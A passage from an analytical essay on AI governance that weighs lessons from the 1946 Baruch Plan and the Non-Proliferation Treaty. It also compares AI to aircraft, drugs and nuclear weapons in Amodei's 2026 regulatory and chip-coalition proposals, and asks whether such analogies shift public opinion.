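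The record supports the pessimists about 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent, and by the middle of the year the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

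But this was one negotiation, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on its outcome. They think control might have been possible in very different circumstances, for example if military power had been equal or Stalin had died in 1945. The Quincy Institute points out that governments later reached more limited agreements, many during periods of intense distrust. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then worked together, mostly tacitly, towards the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four of the eight countries, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, have never built a bomb. The treaty may not be the main reason, and it did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands more weapons, but this history makes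 it hard to call nuclear control hopeless.

#### As a warning against locking in a lead

In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They advise anyone proposing an AI agreement not to expect a rival to find it fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

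Soviet officials certainly said this. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process. These complaints were partly propaganda, but the terms did favor the United States. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the earlier plan. But that plan also had the United States give up its bombs last, and if Gromyko was right about Stalin, fairer terms would not have been enough.

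The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this warning. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. This openly locked in an advantage, yet most of the world has joined. Unequal terms may prevent an agreement mainly when a country that could catch up has to accept them. The Soviet Union in 1946 expected to catch up, and so does China today.

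The warning therefore applies to Amodei's June 2026 proposal. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he would like the whole world to join eventually. Amodei presents this as an incentive, but China could see it much as Molotov saw the Baruch Plan, because China's rivals would set the standards and control the chips until China accepted those standards.

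Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be, which may never happen. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, but the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. If they are right, two countries could both have powerful AI and still feel that they had to race.

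#### As evidence that radical proposals can succeed

Zaidi and Dafoe put this reading first, and it is the one the record best supports, provided that "succeed" means only that governments take a proposal seriously. The United States, the only country with the bomb, officially offered to give it up under an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the offer to the spectacular effect of the new weapon and to a widespread feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. Well-organised scientists also helped.

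American support for international control of atomic energy was weak. Some officials backed it only while it required no concessions from the United States, and Baruch's team lost interest when the Soviets refused its preferred terms. People who want an international authority for AI can fairly say that their idea has a respectable history, but they would still need a reason to think governments will keep supporting it once they have to make concessions.

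The warning about lopsided terms is the most useful of the three readings for someone drafting an AI agreement, because the drafter can use it to decide what to change. It also passes May and Neustadt's test better than the first reading does. It depends on one similarity, a leading country asking its rival to accept terms that preserve the lead, and people can check any proposal for that.

### Aircraft, drugs and bombs

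People compare AI with many things besides the bomb. Matthijs Maas examines why these comparisons matter for policy in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review from 2023. He lists 55 of them and, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), sorts them into five categories. They range from fire and the human brain to first contact with aliens. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that Maas doesn't consider any of the usual terms strictly right or wrong, but thinks policymakers should choose them carefully. For example, a government that sees AI as a "critical strategic asset" will probably want to guard it, while one that sees it as a "generally enabling technology" will probably want to spread it.

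In his June essay, Amodei used different comparisons for different policies. For domestic regulation, he thought the best analogy at that stage was with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He therefore wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

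In discussing foreign policy, Amodei compared AI to nuclear weapons and proposed a coalition to control the supply of chips. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, which could require stricter rules.

Different comparisons can serve different purposes, but each brings its own assumptions. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and tell manufacturers what to fix. That method works only if people survive the failures and can learn from them, and Amodei fears that some AI failures would threaten humanity. Engineers also have a much better understanding of why an aircraft stays up than anyone has of how a large AI model reaches its answers.

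The comparison with drugs is also awkward because drug approval is slow. Amodei complains in the same essay that regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a drug, and he wants them to go faster as AI speeds up medical research. An AI model held back that long would be obsolete by the time it was released. He can reasonably adopt the principle of testing before release without the timetable, but someone who wanted AI development to slow down could argue for the timetable too.

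In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) tries to avoid this kind of selective borrowing by starting from the properties of AI. If AI turns out to pose little risk, governments could treat it much as they treated the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model than those for nuclear technology. This method is more careful, but it can't settle the argument, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will still choose different precedents.

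### Whether a comparison changes people's minds

The choice of comparison matters more if it changes what people want than if it only helps them defend what they already wanted. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, and another contained reminders of Vietnam. The reminders were irrelevant to the decision, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

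That experiment concerned war, and its result may not apply to views about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the metaphors the public uses for AI. Its premise is that people often struggle to describe their views of a complicated technology directly, so a metaphor may reveal more than an ordinary survey question. Collecting metaphors can show which comparisons people already make, but not how a new one from a politician or an executive affects their views.

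To test that, researchers would describe the same AI model to randomly chosen groups, comparing it to an aircraft for one group and to a bomb for another, and ask each group what rules it wanted. They should also tell some participants where the comparison fails, because George Ball's experience suggests that pointing out the differences may do little to change anyone's mind.
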